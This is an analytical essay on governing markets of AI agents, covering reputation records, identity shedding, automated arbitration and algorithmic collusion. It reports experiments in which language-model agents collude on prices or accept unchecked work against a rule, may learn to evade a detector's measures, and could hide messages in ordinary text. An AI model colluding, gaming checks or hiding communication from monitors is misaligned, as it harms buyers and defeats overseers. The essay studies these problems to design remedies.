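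Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure what honest agents lost under their rule, but they cite figures for CaMeL, a system that stops untrusted data from redirecting an agent. With CaMeL, agents completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% without any defence. With a stricter version, they completed 67%. Trading halts have a similar drawback, since they stop honest trades along with harmful ones.

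Whether a strict rule is worth having depends on both how rare the exceptions are and how valuable they are. Suppose a marketplace turns away every unregistered seller. Of fifty such sellers, 49 would each cheat a buyer out of $30, and one has the only spare part that would save a factory $2,000. The rule prevents $1,470 of fraud but costs the factory $2,000.

The marketplace could send such cases to a person, but a busy market may produce too many to review. The marketplace could instead let an unregistered seller trade after posting a $100 bond, which the buyer would receive if the seller cheated. A dishonest seller would risk $100 to gain $30, so the bond would deter fraud if buyers could prove more than 30% of cases. But someone would have to decide who was telling the truth, cheaply enough for a $30 dispute.

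## Reputation records, private judges and arbitration

Medieval merchants also had disputes that no court would settle cheaply. A buyer who discovered bad cloth after the seller had gone home to another country could do little about it. Yet merchants still traded over long distances, and some economists think this was possible because traders kept records of one another's conduct.

### The law merchant model

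Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, take their example from the fairs of Champagne, where much of Europe's long-distance trade took place in the thirteenth century. A good reputation can keep traders honest even if the same two people seldom meet, but only if others know how each trader has behaved. In a large community, it would cost far too much for everybody to follow everybody else. The model solves this with a private judge, the "law merchant", who keeps a short record and has no power to use force. In each round, traders meet new partners and go through six steps:

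1. **Query.** Each trader can pay the judge to find out whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. **Trade.** Each trader either deals honestly or cheats.
3. **Complaint.** A victim can pay to complain, but only after having made a query.
4. **Judgment.** If the complaint is true, the judge orders the cheat to pay damages.
5. **Payment.** The cheat pays or refuses.
6. **Record.** The judge records any unpaid judgment and reports it to future partners who ask.

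Traders deal honestly only if both have made a query and neither has an unpaid judgment. Suppose an honest trade earns each side $100, while cheating an honest partner earns $300. A query costs $10, a complaint costs $20 and damages are $250. If a trader has an 80% chance of returning after each round, they can expect four more rounds. Each earns $90 after the query fee, so a clean record is worth $360.

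Cheating brings an extra $200 but costs $250 in damages, so it does not pay. A trader who has cheated anyway will pay the $250 to avoid losing $360. A victim will spend $20 to recover $250. In symbols, the system works when

*δ*(*v* − *Q*) / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *J* ≥ max(*g*, *C*)

where *δ* is the chance of another round, *v* the gain from an honest trade, *Q* the cost of a query, *J* the damages, *g* the extra gain from cheating and *C* the cost of complaining. Damages must be large enough to deter but small enough that the cheat would rather pay than leave the market. If the chance of another round fell to 60%, future trade would be worth only $135. Cheats would refuse to pay more than that, and damages below $200 would not deter them, so no judgment would work.

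Milgrom and colleagues emphasise that the system gets traders to do things that take effort or money, including checking on partners, giving evidence and paying damages. Checking is worthwhile because only traders who query can complain. But the judge must be honest too, since a corrupt one could threaten to record false judgments. Fear of losing fees restrains a judge only if traders notice the corruption and can go elsewhere, but the agents in CoordX World kept complaining to a host that rejected every complaint.

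### Merchant coalitions and the historical dispute

The economic historian Avner Greif described how eleventh-century Jewish traders from the Maghreb kept their agents honest without a judge. The traders shipped goods around the Mediterranean and hired one another as agents in distant ports. According to Greif, they formed a coalition whose members all refused to hire anyone who had cheated one of them. Each merchant had a selfish reason to join the boycott. A modest commission kept an agent honest if he would lose future work with other merchants by stealing, but an agent they were already boycotting had less to lose and would have needed a higher commission.

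Historians dispute both accounts. *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2012) finds that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs, and that the fairs rose and declined with the policies of public authorities. Edwards and Ogilvie also argue, against Greif, that the Maghribi traders used courts and that there is little evidence of collective boycotts, though Greif has defended his account. *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* (Almendares, 2025) notes that some researchers doubt the law merchant ever existed as a legal code.

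The model's use as a precedent depends on the history, though its logic does not. If officials with power over people and goods enforced debts at the Champagne fairs, a marketplace for AI agents that copied only the private records would leave out an important part of what worked.

### When a new name costs less than a bad record

AI agents have one clear advantage over medieval merchants. Software can look up a record or file a complaint for almost nothing, which matters because nobody would pay $10 to check on a trade worth a few cents. The other conditions of the model are harder to meet.

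The first is that a trader cannot easily get a new name. If a name costs $5, a cheat can avoid both paying $250 and losing $360 of future trade by dropping its name and returning under another, which economists call whitewashing. Cheating then earns it $195 more than honesty in every round. In the example, no level of damages would deter cheating unless a name cost at least $200.

Harsher reputation records do not help. Hadfield and Koh ask whether a marketplace should permanently blacklist an agent that broke a contract, perhaps by accident. In the law merchant model, a cheat who pays the damages keeps a clean record. Under a permanent ban, even an agent that made an honest mistake would have reason to spend $5 on a new name.

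A marketplace can make it expensive to start again under a new name by requiring a $250 deposit. Buyers who distrust newcomers can have the same effect. If they pay new sellers $50 less on each of the first five trades, starting again also costs $250. But honest newcomers bear these costs too, and an operator that wanted to start a thousand honest agents would need $250,000.

In *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it "identity shedding" when an agent keeps its skills and money but discards its reputation and debts. They propose "soulbound" credentials, which an agent cannot transfer. These would stop a cheat from buying an honest agent's record, but the cheat's owner could still obtain a second credential unless the issuer checked who the owner was, as a register of responsible people would. Chaffer and colleagues compare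 agents with ships, which maritime law can hold liable even when their owners are far away or unknown. However, a creditor can seize a ship in port even if it has a new name, whereas software has no physical body to seize.

Under another proposal, insurers would put up deposits for other people's agents. The insurer would charge a premium, inspect the agent's records in private and lose the deposit if the agent misbehaved. An honest newcomer might then pay a few dollars instead of tying up $250. But the insurer would have to be good at spotting cheats, because a cheat would be willing to pay the same premium.

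### Records that traders can erase or invent

Some communities can stay honest without records. In a model by the economist Michihiro Kandori, anyone who has been cheated starts cheating everyone else. Dishonesty then spreads until it harms the trader who started it, and fear of this can keep patient traders honest if the community is small enough. But one mistake can ruin the whole market. If each cheating trader leads one more to cheat in every round, the cheating can reach a thousand traders in ten rounds, which AI agents might complete in seconds. With a record of who cheated, traders can punish only the cheater.

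Even accurate records can cause problems. Hadfield and Koh cite research suggesting that buyers may concentrate on a few sellers with long, favourable histories, and that erasing some records may leave short-term traders better off. They also cite the economist Harry Pei, who found that when traders can manipulate their own records, cooperation always breaks down if the traders are long-lived but can sometimes survive if they are "medium-lived".

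Erasing bad entries can do more harm the longer an agent trades. Suppose an agent cheats in nine deals out of ten and deletes every bad entry. After 1,000 deals it has 100 good entries, the same as an honest agent after 100 deals. A buyer who cannot see how long each has been trading cannot tell them apart. A human trader might need years to build such a record, but a busy AI agent could do it in an afternoon.

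Favorable entries can also be false. Most x402 payments seem to be fictitious or to pass between linked accounts, so an agent's payment history is poor evidence of satisfied customers unless someone removes the payments it made to itself. Even a truthful history may describe a model that the operator has since replaced. In Anthropic's office market, a reputation attached to Celine's name would have covered both models that sold her bike, the stronger and the weaker.

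In Ng and Shen's simulated market, cutting links with cheats helped honest agents more than published trust scores did, which suggests that agents need to be able to act on a record as well as read it. RepuNet, a 2025 framework for groups of language-model agents, lets agents do both. They form opinions of one another from experience and gossip, then decide whom to stay connected to. Its designers report that this sustained cooperation in two simulated settings and isolated agents that exploited others. The designers also found that the agents preferred to pass on good news, which would weaken a system that relies on victims to report cheats.

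### Agents with a short future

The last condition is a long future, which many AI agents lack because they exist for a single task. An agent that will shut down after selling one dataset loses nothing by ruining its reputation. If the record belongs to the owner instead, a bad reputation puts the owner's future business at risk, however briefly each agent lasts.

Hadfield and Koh also raise the possibility of letting agents sell their records. An agent about to stop trading would then have a reason to stay honest, because a clean record would fetch a higher price. But the buyer may want the record only to cheat people who trust it. Soulbound credentials would prevent such sales and would also remove this incentive to stay honest.

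Speed also lets an agent cheat many partners before its reputation suffers. The law merchant updates the record after every trade, but an agent could make hundreds of deals before the first victim complained. In the earlier example, cheating in one deal brings an extra $200 and puts $360 of future trade at risk. Cheating in two deals at once brings $400, so it becomes profitable to cheat and leave the market. A marketplace could limit how many unfinished deals an agent may have, and raise the limit as the agent's record becomes more valuable.

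### Who decides a dispute

A reputation system also needs someone to decide which complaints are true. The law merchant model assumes a judge who never makes mistakes. Current schemes for AI agents differ in how much they leave to software:

| Scheme | What it decides | Who decides | Speed | Appeal | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Context Protocol, a standard for recording terms | Nothing, but it helps prove what the terms were | Nobody | Immediate | None needed | Either side can repeat the check |
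| AI Arbitrator, a service for business disputes | Who owes what, from documents alone | A person, using a draft by AI | Weeks | To a court, on narrow grounds | None published |
| Kleros, a system of online juries | The question the parties submit | Randomly chosen jurors | Days or weeks | To a larger jury | Mostly individual cases |
| Three-tier oversight, a proposal from Google DeepMind researchers | Whether to stop an agent, and who was in the right | Software first, then human experts | Immediate for a halt | Hard cases go to people | None, because nobody has tested it at scale |

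The American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers arbitrations, and the company Integra Ledger maintain the Legal Context Protocol, a standard that dates from June 2026. The association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains that people leave evidence of their bargains in messages, drafts and signed copies, whereas the records of two software agents may be incomplete or contradict each other.

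A seller who adopts the Legal Context Protocol puts a small file at a fixed address on its website. According to the specification, the file needs to contain only a link to the seller's terms. In the fuller version, the buyer's agent downloads the terms before paying and calculates their cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one word. The agent then checks that code against the one the seller quoted. The payment record includes the fingerprint, and each side keeps a copy of the terms.

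Suppose a seller promises 10,000 checked addresses and later insists that it promised only 1,000. The buyer can produce its copy of the document, recalculate the fingerprint and show that it matches the one in the payment. But the fingerprint cannot settle a dispute about whether anyone checked the addresses. The minimal version proves even less, because it includes only a link and the seller can replace the linked document.

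The American Arbitration Association acknowledges that the Legal Context Protocol does not make an agreement enforceable, but the protocol's *Examples* treat an agent that finds the terms and goes ahead as having consented to them. A court could reject that legal argument. The file containing the terms can also name a procedure for disputes, but according to the association's *Blockchain & Web3 Disputes*, it does not have to. Two agents could therefore have a perfect record of their terms without having agreed on who would judge a dispute.

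### An arbitrator that drafts but does not sign

In arbitration, the parties choose a private decision-maker and agree to be bound by the result. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2025) describes an automated version. Both sides must agree to use it. They submit documents and confirm that the software has summarised their arguments correctly. The software then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts a decision, called an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, which the parties never see, changes it if necessary and issues the award.

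The American Arbitration Association trained its AI arbitrator on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to Mondaq's *AI arbitrators have now arrived at least in some cases*. It first offered the tool for two-party construction disputes with no live witnesses, and has since added commercial disputes of the same kind. The association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, advertises decisions 20–25% faster and 35–45% cheaper. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) projects a greater time saving, with cases taking 30 to 45 days, compared with 60 to 75 for an ordinary case decided on documents.

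There was little experience to support these figures when they were published. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not produced its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. The association has published estimates of time and cost but no measure of accuracy. To measure it, the association could give the same files to several human arbitrators who had not seen the software's drafts, then check whether the drafts differed from the arbitrators' decisions more often than those decisions differed from one another.

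Kolt cites research both for and against the view that language models can judge. In the title of one critical study, the legal scholar Jonathan Choi calls off-the-shelf models "unreliable judges". An arbitrator who checks each draft may catch many errors, but the checking limits how quickly the arbitrator can rule. An agent that caused losses of 50 cents a second would do about $1.3 million of damage in 30 days, so someone else would have to stop it before the arbitrator ruled.

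Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes how the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award after finding that the arbitrator had relied on cases and legal writings that an AI system had invented. A care provider and its association had claimed about C$1,225,000 from Santé Québec, a public health authority, and the arbitrator had dismissed the claim because they missed a 90-day deadline. The court held that he had in effect delegated his decision and failed to verify the result. It ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

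The court agreed with the arbitrator that the 90-day deadline was valid. It also held that an arbitrator's error of law is not a ground for annulment, as Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* explains. A court may therefore let a wrong award stand if a person reached it properly, and annul a defensible one if the arbitrator left the reasoning to a machine. This protects people's right to the judge they chose, but it makes annulments a poor measure of how often automated decisions are wrong.

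It also leaves open what would happen if both sides knowingly chose a fully automated judge, which the Quebec parties had not done. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports similar uncertainty in the United States about how much automation the century-old federal arbitration law permits.

### Juries of strangers and overseers made of software

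Chaffer and colleagues want disputes decided inside the networks where agents trade. Their main model is Kleros, which takes its name from the random selection of jurors in ancient Athens. Jurors deposit tokens for a chance to serve, and those who vote with the majority earn money at the expense of those who don't. The system holds the disputed money and pays it out according to the verdict, so the winner does not have to pursue the loser for payment.

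In an early trial, Kleros invited people to submit pictures of dogs to a list and offered a bounty to anyone who got another animal past the checks. A user called Ricky succeeded with a white cat photographed in snow and claimed the bounty. The rules required the picture to "clearly show" a cat. Kleros argued that it did not, and the jurors agreed.

Chaffer and colleagues see this as a success for public argument over what a rule means. It is weaker evidence of accuracy, since they also say that the picture was unmistakably of a cat. Kleros was a party to a dispute in its own court, and the jurors held tokens whose value depended on Kleros. The payment rule is another weakness, because a juror who believes Ricky but expects most others to side with Kleros earns more by voting for Kleros.

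Larger juries are more accurate only if the jurors make different mistakes. If three jurors judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 78% of the time. With a hundred such jurors, the majority would almost never be wrong. But a hundred copies of one AI model that all made the same mistakes would still be right only 70% of the time.

For faster decisions, Chaffer and colleagues turn to a three-tier plan by Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind. Software overseers watch transactions and flag suspicious ones. Automatic measures can then pause a payment or isolate an agent while preserving the evidence. Human experts decide only the cases that are new, important or morally difficult. This division makes sense because a pause is easier to undo than a final judgment. But a dishonest agent may try to get a competitor paused, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that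 AI judges would need independent providers, strict testing and protection against manipulation.

Chaffer and colleagues also discuss AETHER, a system in which only agents that score highly for "intelligence" and past compliance can join the rotating committees that judge others. An unfavorable judgment lowers an agent's score and its chances of winning work or serving on a committee. The system gives agents a reason to behave, but it also lets established agents rule on complaints against themselves and their newer competitors. Any bias in the first committees' decisions would affect who serves on the next ones.

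### Agents as litigants

AI agents may also bring cases. Kolt describes them as future "consumers of law" that would use contracts and courts to get things done. An agent that had paid for market data and received nothing might demand a refund or sue. Since agents have no standing to sue, Kolt suggests they might hire people through services such as Rent-A-Human. A hired person could take papers to court, but the claim would still have to belong to someone the law recognises, usually the agent's owner.

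If owners let agents prepare their claims, victims might pursue far more of the wrongs they suffer, which would strengthen deterrence. Ng and Shen found that agents may not complain unprompted, but an owner could instruct an agent to pursue every claim worth more than the filing fee.

Courts could not absorb a large increase in cases without more staff or simpler procedures. Suppose a court receives and decides 1,000 cases a month. If filings double, it falls behind by 1,000 cases a month, and after two years a new claimant has to wait two years for a decision. The delay would hurt honest claimants and benefit cheats.

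The smallest disputes would be the hardest to justify resolving. If buyers disputed one in a thousand of the roughly 20 million x402 payments that could be real trade, there would be 20,000 cases, worth about $6,400 in total at the average payment of 32 cents. At 15 minutes each, a person would need 5,000 hours to decide them. *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (2025), a draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, proposes a standard format in which software could handle such disputes between agents. Anyone can submit a draft, and publication does not imply the IETF's approval.

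Higher fees would reduce the number of cases, but small victims would again be unable to afford to complain. Combining cases may work better. If one seller's faulty agent sent the same bad data to 20,000 buyers on the same terms, a judge could examine the data once and order refunds for all of them. Matching fingerprints would show that the terms were identical, and the payment records would show whom to repay.

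## Collusion among agents and competition law

Buyers who pay too much because sellers have stopped competing may never notice, unlike the 20,000 buyers of bad data, who could show a judge what they had received. The sellers also may not have broken the law. Collusion is conduct by competitors that holds prices above the competitive level, but American competition law generally punishes it only when there is an agreement. Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains that the federal Sherman Act and California's Cartwright Act both prohibit agreements in restraint of trade, such as fixing prices, rigging bids or dividing up a market. A seller that charges a high price hoping its rival will do the same has not made an agreement.

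### High prices without an agreement

Suppose two agents sell identical weather data. At a high price each earns $100 a day, and at the competitive price each earns $60. An agent that undercuts the high price takes most of the customers and earns $150 a day until its rival cuts too, after which both earn $60. If the rival takes a day to respond, the agent gains an extra $50 once and then loses $40 a day while prices stay low, so after two days of low prices it has lost more than it gained. If both agents expect this, the price stays high even though they have never exchanged a message. Economists call this tacit collusion.

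Faster price responses make tacit collusion easier. If the rival responds within a minute, the extra $50 from undercutting shrinks to about 3 cents, and the losses from even a very short price war outweigh it.

The law tolerates tacit collusion partly because it is hard to say what the seller should have done instead. A court can order two managers to stop meeting, but it cannot sensibly order a shop to ignore its competitor's prices. The rule also relies on people usually finding it difficult to keep prices high without talking. Talking leaves evidence, so a ban on agreements catches many of the worst cases. If programs can keep prices high without talking, the ban will catch fewer of those cases.

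### Pricing programs that learn

Researchers began to discuss algorithmic collusion around 2015, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), but the concern spread after a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and three other economists. They used Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices, scores how profitable each one has been in each situation, and increasingly chooses the price with the best score. Two such programs competing in a simulated market learned to charge more than the competitive price, though they could not communicate and nobody had designed them to collude. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained such programs again and forced one to cut its price. The other responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the first program lost money.

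In a paper first released in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that pricing agents built on language models also kept prices above the competitive level, without instructions to collude. Innocuous phrases in the prompt changed how high prices went, so the result depends partly on wording that a shop owner might choose without thinking about competition. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer claimed the first experimental study of such agents.

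There is less evidence from real markets. Hadfield and Koh cite research on Germany's petrol stations, which began to use algorithmic pricing in 2017. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) cites Delta Air Lines' announcement that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares, but this shows only that firms delegate pricing to AI and isn't evidence that the prices are collusive.

The same paper argues that earlier experiments made collusion look too easy by using identical or nearly identical agents. A less patient agent gives less weight to the price war that would follow a price cut, so it has more reason to undercut the other. In the weather example, an agent whose owner will shut it down tomorrow would take the extra $50.

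### Human tools against cartels

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the ways competition authorities prevent or break up cartels into sanctions, leniency, monitoring, market design and governance. It proposes a version of each for AI agents.

Sanctions work only if the offender minds being punished. The European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, and an Australian court fined the former heads of two waste companies and banned them from managing corporations for five years. Idowu and colleagues suggest punishing AI agents by lowering their scores during training, taking away their tools or excluding them from the market. In a simulation they cite, researchers penalised pricing programs whenever they charged more than the market average, and collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew.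 But the penalty was part of the programs' learning process, which an outside regulator would not normally control, and an honest seller with unusually high costs would have been penalised too. Exclusion, like a bad reputation, fails if the agent can return under a new name.

Leniency programmes give immunity to the first cartel member to confess. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion this way. An AI agent faces no fine or prison sentence, so immunity alone gives it no reason to confess, though it can give the agent's owner a reason. If a firm finds messages in which its agent fixed prices with a rival's agent, it has good reason to report them before the rival does. But if the two agents kept prices high without an agreement, the owner has committed no offence that immunity could cover.

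Idowu and colleagues propose that a platform penalise agents themselves for collusive patterns, but spare the first agent to break the pattern and hand over its logs. This might influence an agent that plans ahead and values its score. However, they acknowledge that an agent may have learned to charge high prices without representing them as collusion, in which case it would have nothing to confess.

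A rule that Banerjee proposed in 2023 avoids this problem because it requires no confession. It guarantees the income of the first seller to cut its price if the others then cut theirs to punish it. In the weather example, the regulator would top up the first seller's income from $60 a day to $100 during a price war, so undercutting would be safe. In theory, both sellers cut at once and the regulator never pays. But a rival that lowers its price may simply be competing, so the regulator could be paying sellers for ordinary competition. Sellers might also take turns colluding and collecting the top-up.

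Monitoring requires investigators to recognise suspicious prices and then find out what caused them. Authorities already use statistical tests to find odd patterns in electricity bids and public tenders, and then search for documents. AI agents can produce far better records, including every message, price and change to memory. Investigators could also rerun an episode with some of the messages removed. But coordination is hard to distinguish from coincidence. Two agents with similar training may choose the same price because they interpret the market the same way, and in a new market nobody knows what competitive prices would be. Language models can also hide messages in ordinary text.

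Market design makes collusion harder from the start. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can secretly undercut the others and win before they can react. In one European case, container shipping companies had to stop announcing price increases they might not carry out. France admitted a fourth mobile phone operator in 2012, and the three existing ones, which had all avoided cheap plans, soon launched discount brands. For AI agents, a marketplace could delay or combine information about rivals' prices, change sellers' names regularly or keep bringing in new agents. In the weather example, hiding each price for a day would restore the $50 gain from undercutting. But buyers also use current prices to compare offers, and changing sellers' names would destroy the reputation records they rely on.

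Governance covers the procedures around a market, such as independent observers at bid meetings and the regular rotation of officials. Some authorities make bidders certify that they set their bids independently, which makes a false statement easier to prosecute. This relies on the signer knowing how the firm chose its bid, but the owner of an AI agent could honestly sign without knowing what the agent had learned to do. Idowu and colleagues suggest documenting how developers trained each agent, testing groups of agents in simulations before release, and giving people the power to shut a market down. They add that agents may switch strategies in hours, while rules take years to change.

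### Fines in a simulated duopoly

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a combination of monitoring and escalating sanctions in a Cournot market, where firms decide how much to produce and their total output determines the price. Two firms, each run by a language model, could make the same two goods. The firms did not communicate, but they could see each other's past output, prices and profits.

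Firms can collude by dividing the market. In an earlier study that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate, the price of each good was $100 minus $0.50 for every unit of it produced. Suppose one firm can make the first good for $40 a unit and the second for $50, while its rival has the opposite costs. If both firms compete in both goods, each price settles at about $63 and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm makes only the good it can produce more cheaply, prices rise to $70 and each can earn $1,800.

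Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The grade depended on how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each good, compared with the competitive outcome. They ran three conditions 90 times each, using three models alone and in mixed pairs:

| Condition | Mean tier | Strong or severe (tiers 3 and 4) | Severe (tier 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
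| No rules | 3.100 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written principles in the prompt that forbid collusion | 3.022 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and escalating penalties | 1.822 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

Written principles made little difference overall, and one model, GPT-5 Mini, colluded more with them than without. The third condition worked as follows:

1. Before the first round, the system published its rules in a file that nobody could alter unnoticed.
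2. A simple detection program, which did not use a language model, looked for four signs in the firms' output. These were sudden moves in the same direction, output levels that stayed unusually close together, one firm dominating a good, and a firm concentrating on one good.
3. If the signs were strong enough, a second program gave the firm a warning, then a fine, and finally a suspension.
4. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of the firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm could not produce anything for a fixed period, such as five rounds.
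5. A firm whose market returned to normal for two rounds earned a credit that could reduce its fine by one level.
6. Before each decision, both firms received a notice of their status, and the system logged every step.

These fines were large compared with the gain from collusion. With the prices in the example, dividing the market earns a firm an extra $356 a round, and the lowest fine takes $630 of its $1,800. By the ordinary deterrence condition, the lowest fine deters collusion if the firm expects to pay it in more than about 56% of rounds, while the highest fine does so at 20%.

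The system intervened in all but nine of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. The agents therefore seem to have responded to penalties they received, as well as to the threat of penalties.

Whether customers gained is less certain. The detector and the collusion grade were both based on dominance and specialisation, so the agents may partly have learned to avoid what the detector measured. Total profits were 16% lower than with no rules, but the fines themselves may account for some of that reduction. No condition tested notices without fines, so part of the effect may come from the notices, which told the agents each round what they were doing wrong.

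In the experiment, pairs of different models also colluded about as much as pairs running the same model, so using different developers' models may not be enough to prevent collusion.

### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Penalties were much less reliable in an October 2026 experiment reported in *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), which involved code review rather than pricing. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each examined a piece of code and had to decide whether to accept the other's verdict on a different piece. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after reading the other's complete log. The logs ran from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but messages could contain only 200, so the agents could follow the rule only by rejecting every verdict. However, they earned 10 points for each correct judgement of the other's work, and the correct judgement was usually to accept. Cahyono counted it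 as collusion when both agents accepted.

Once a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history and continued it under different conditions, using 15 pairs for each of three models. The table shows how often both agents accepted afterwards:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped, and the agents knew | 56% | 100% | 97% |
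| 10-point penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent's memory wiped, reward continued | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories wiped, reward continued | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Wiping both agents' memories ended collusion completely only if the reward also stopped. If the reward continued, new DeepSeek agents soon learned to collude. Replacing only one agent was even less effective, because the other kept accepting unchecked work even after the reward stopped. The simplest remedy was to remove the message limit, which had made the rule impossible to follow. The agents then read the complete logs and accepted only 2 of 135 deliberately faulty pieces of work.

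The penalty was probably too small to test deterrence well. If it was deducted from the usual 10 points, an agent that correctly accepted work without verifying it earned nothing, the same as if it had wrongly rejected good work. Agents no longer gained by colluding, but they did hardly any better by obeying the rule.

Two other differences may explain why penalties worked better in the Cournot market. Firms there learned from the notices which behaviour had caused the penalty, and in Cahyono's experiment too, penalties had more effect when explained. The Cournot system also imposed its first sanction early, around the fifth round on average, whereas Cahyono waited until the agents had formed a habit. It is uncertain whether the results apply to prices. Cahyono tried two market settings, but new agents did not start out competing in either, so the experiment could not distinguish lasting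 collusion from simple repetition.

### Testing whether anyone would punish a price cut

High prices alone do not show what keeps them high. Tran and Yu therefore copied a running market and forced one firm in the copy to cut its price for a single period. If both firms charged 1.81, for example, one would charge 1.63 in the copy. The two markets used the same random numbers, so later differences came mostly from the cut. A firm that cared only about current profit would respond to a rival's cut by lowering its own price by roughly 30–45% as much. Tran and Yu counted a response as enforcement only if it was larger than that and made the original cut unprofitable.

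Tran and Yu then trained copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different opponents. One group learned to keep prices high against an opponent that copied its last price. Another learned to match price cuts against an opponent that repeatedly undercut it. When the agents were paired with copies of themselves, the first group earned 1.50 times the competitive profit and the second earned 1.49 times.

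These nearly identical profits had different causes. In the first kind of pair, neither firm responded when the other cut its price by 10%, so the firm that made the cut earned more. The agents had learned to avoid price cuts as if their rival would punish them, but neither agent would do so. In the second kind, the rival matched the cut in full, and in four of nine training runs the firm that cut its price lost money. An investigator who looked only at prices and profits could not have told the two kinds of pair apart.

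What the agents wrote was not a reliable guide to their behavior either. Several models wrote about price wars or retaliation, but among those that Tran and Yu had neither trained nor told to punish, only GPT-5.2 retaliated. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and matched price cuts in full, yet reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. A manager's e-mail threatening a price war would be strong evidence of a human cartel, but a similar note in an agent's log is much weaker evidence of collusion.

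The cause of high prices largely determines which remedy will work:

| Cause | What happens after a forced price cut | Remedy most likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| The agents agreed on prices | It depends on the agreement | Ordinary competition law, applied to the owners |
| Rivals punish cuts | The seller that cut loses money | Delay price information, or protect the first seller to cut |
| Agents fear a punishment that nobody would carry out | The seller that cut gains | Bring in one seller willing to cut, or retrain the agents |
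| Agents follow a fixed rule or misread the market | Rivals hardly respond | Correct the agents |
| Training made competitive moves look bad | Rivals may not respond | Change the training |

Delaying price information would not affect an agent that already ignores its rival. A new discount seller would quickly win customers from such an agent, but might give up if the existing sellers matched every cut. Hadfield and Koh describe research suggesting that some programs keep prices high because they have not tried enough alternatives, and that more exploration brings prices closer to the competitive level. A fine might eventually have the same effect, but more exploration addresses the cause directly.

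Collusion is easier to investigate among AI agents than among people because an investigator can copy the agents and rerun the market with one price changed. But the investigator needs a copy of every agent, including its instructions and memory, or a close replica of the market. Tran and Yu tested mostly small models and price cuts that lasted one period, so their test could miss an agent that punishes only repeated cuts.

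### How the law treats pricing software

Recent American statutes deal mainly with software that several competitors share. California's *AB 325* amended the Cartwright Act with effect from 1 January 2026. It prohibits anyone from using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or from coercing someone else into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. Cleary Gottlieb explains that an algorithm is common if it has at least two users and draws on competitors' data.

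Lawyers disagree about how much the amendment changes the law. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* points out that a violation still requires conspiracy or coercion, so the amendment may not ban much that was previously legal. Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) describes coercion as a new basis for liability.

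The change in procedure may matter more. A claimant must now show only that a conspiracy is plausible, and need not allege facts that tend to rule out that the firms acted independently. This helps claimants in cases about software, where parallel prices are often the only evidence available at the start. The new standard applies to every conspiracy claim under the Cartwright Act, but Morgan Lewis notes that federal courts may not follow it.

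New York's law covers only rented homes but is stricter, barring landlords from using certain software to set rents. RealPage, which supplies such software, challenged the law, and a federal judge in Manhattan temporarily blocked part of it. According to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*, the judge thought RealPage "marginally" likely to succeed in arguing that the law restricts speech protected by the First Amendment. The state asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage opposed the request, as Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports. If a price recommendation counts as protected speech, legislators may find it safer to ban agreements about prices than to ban the software that recommends them.

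California's amendment does not cover the programs in Calvano's experiment, which belonged to separate firms and learned high prices independently. A marketplace could go further than the amendment by writing monitoring and fines like those in the Cournot experiment into its terms, since sellers would accept them when they joined. The case is harder when two shops' agents run on the same language model. The model has two users, and if each agent gives it the other shop's prices, a court might treat it as a common pricing algorithm. But California law would still require proof that the shops had conspired or that someone had coerced one of them.

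## Copied errors and hostile messages

Two shops whose agents run on the same model may also make the same mistakes. Hadfield and Koh point out that shopping agents can misjudge what their owners want without distorting prices if the market is large and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If the agents all err in the same direction, prices no longer reflect what people want.

### Errors that do not cancel

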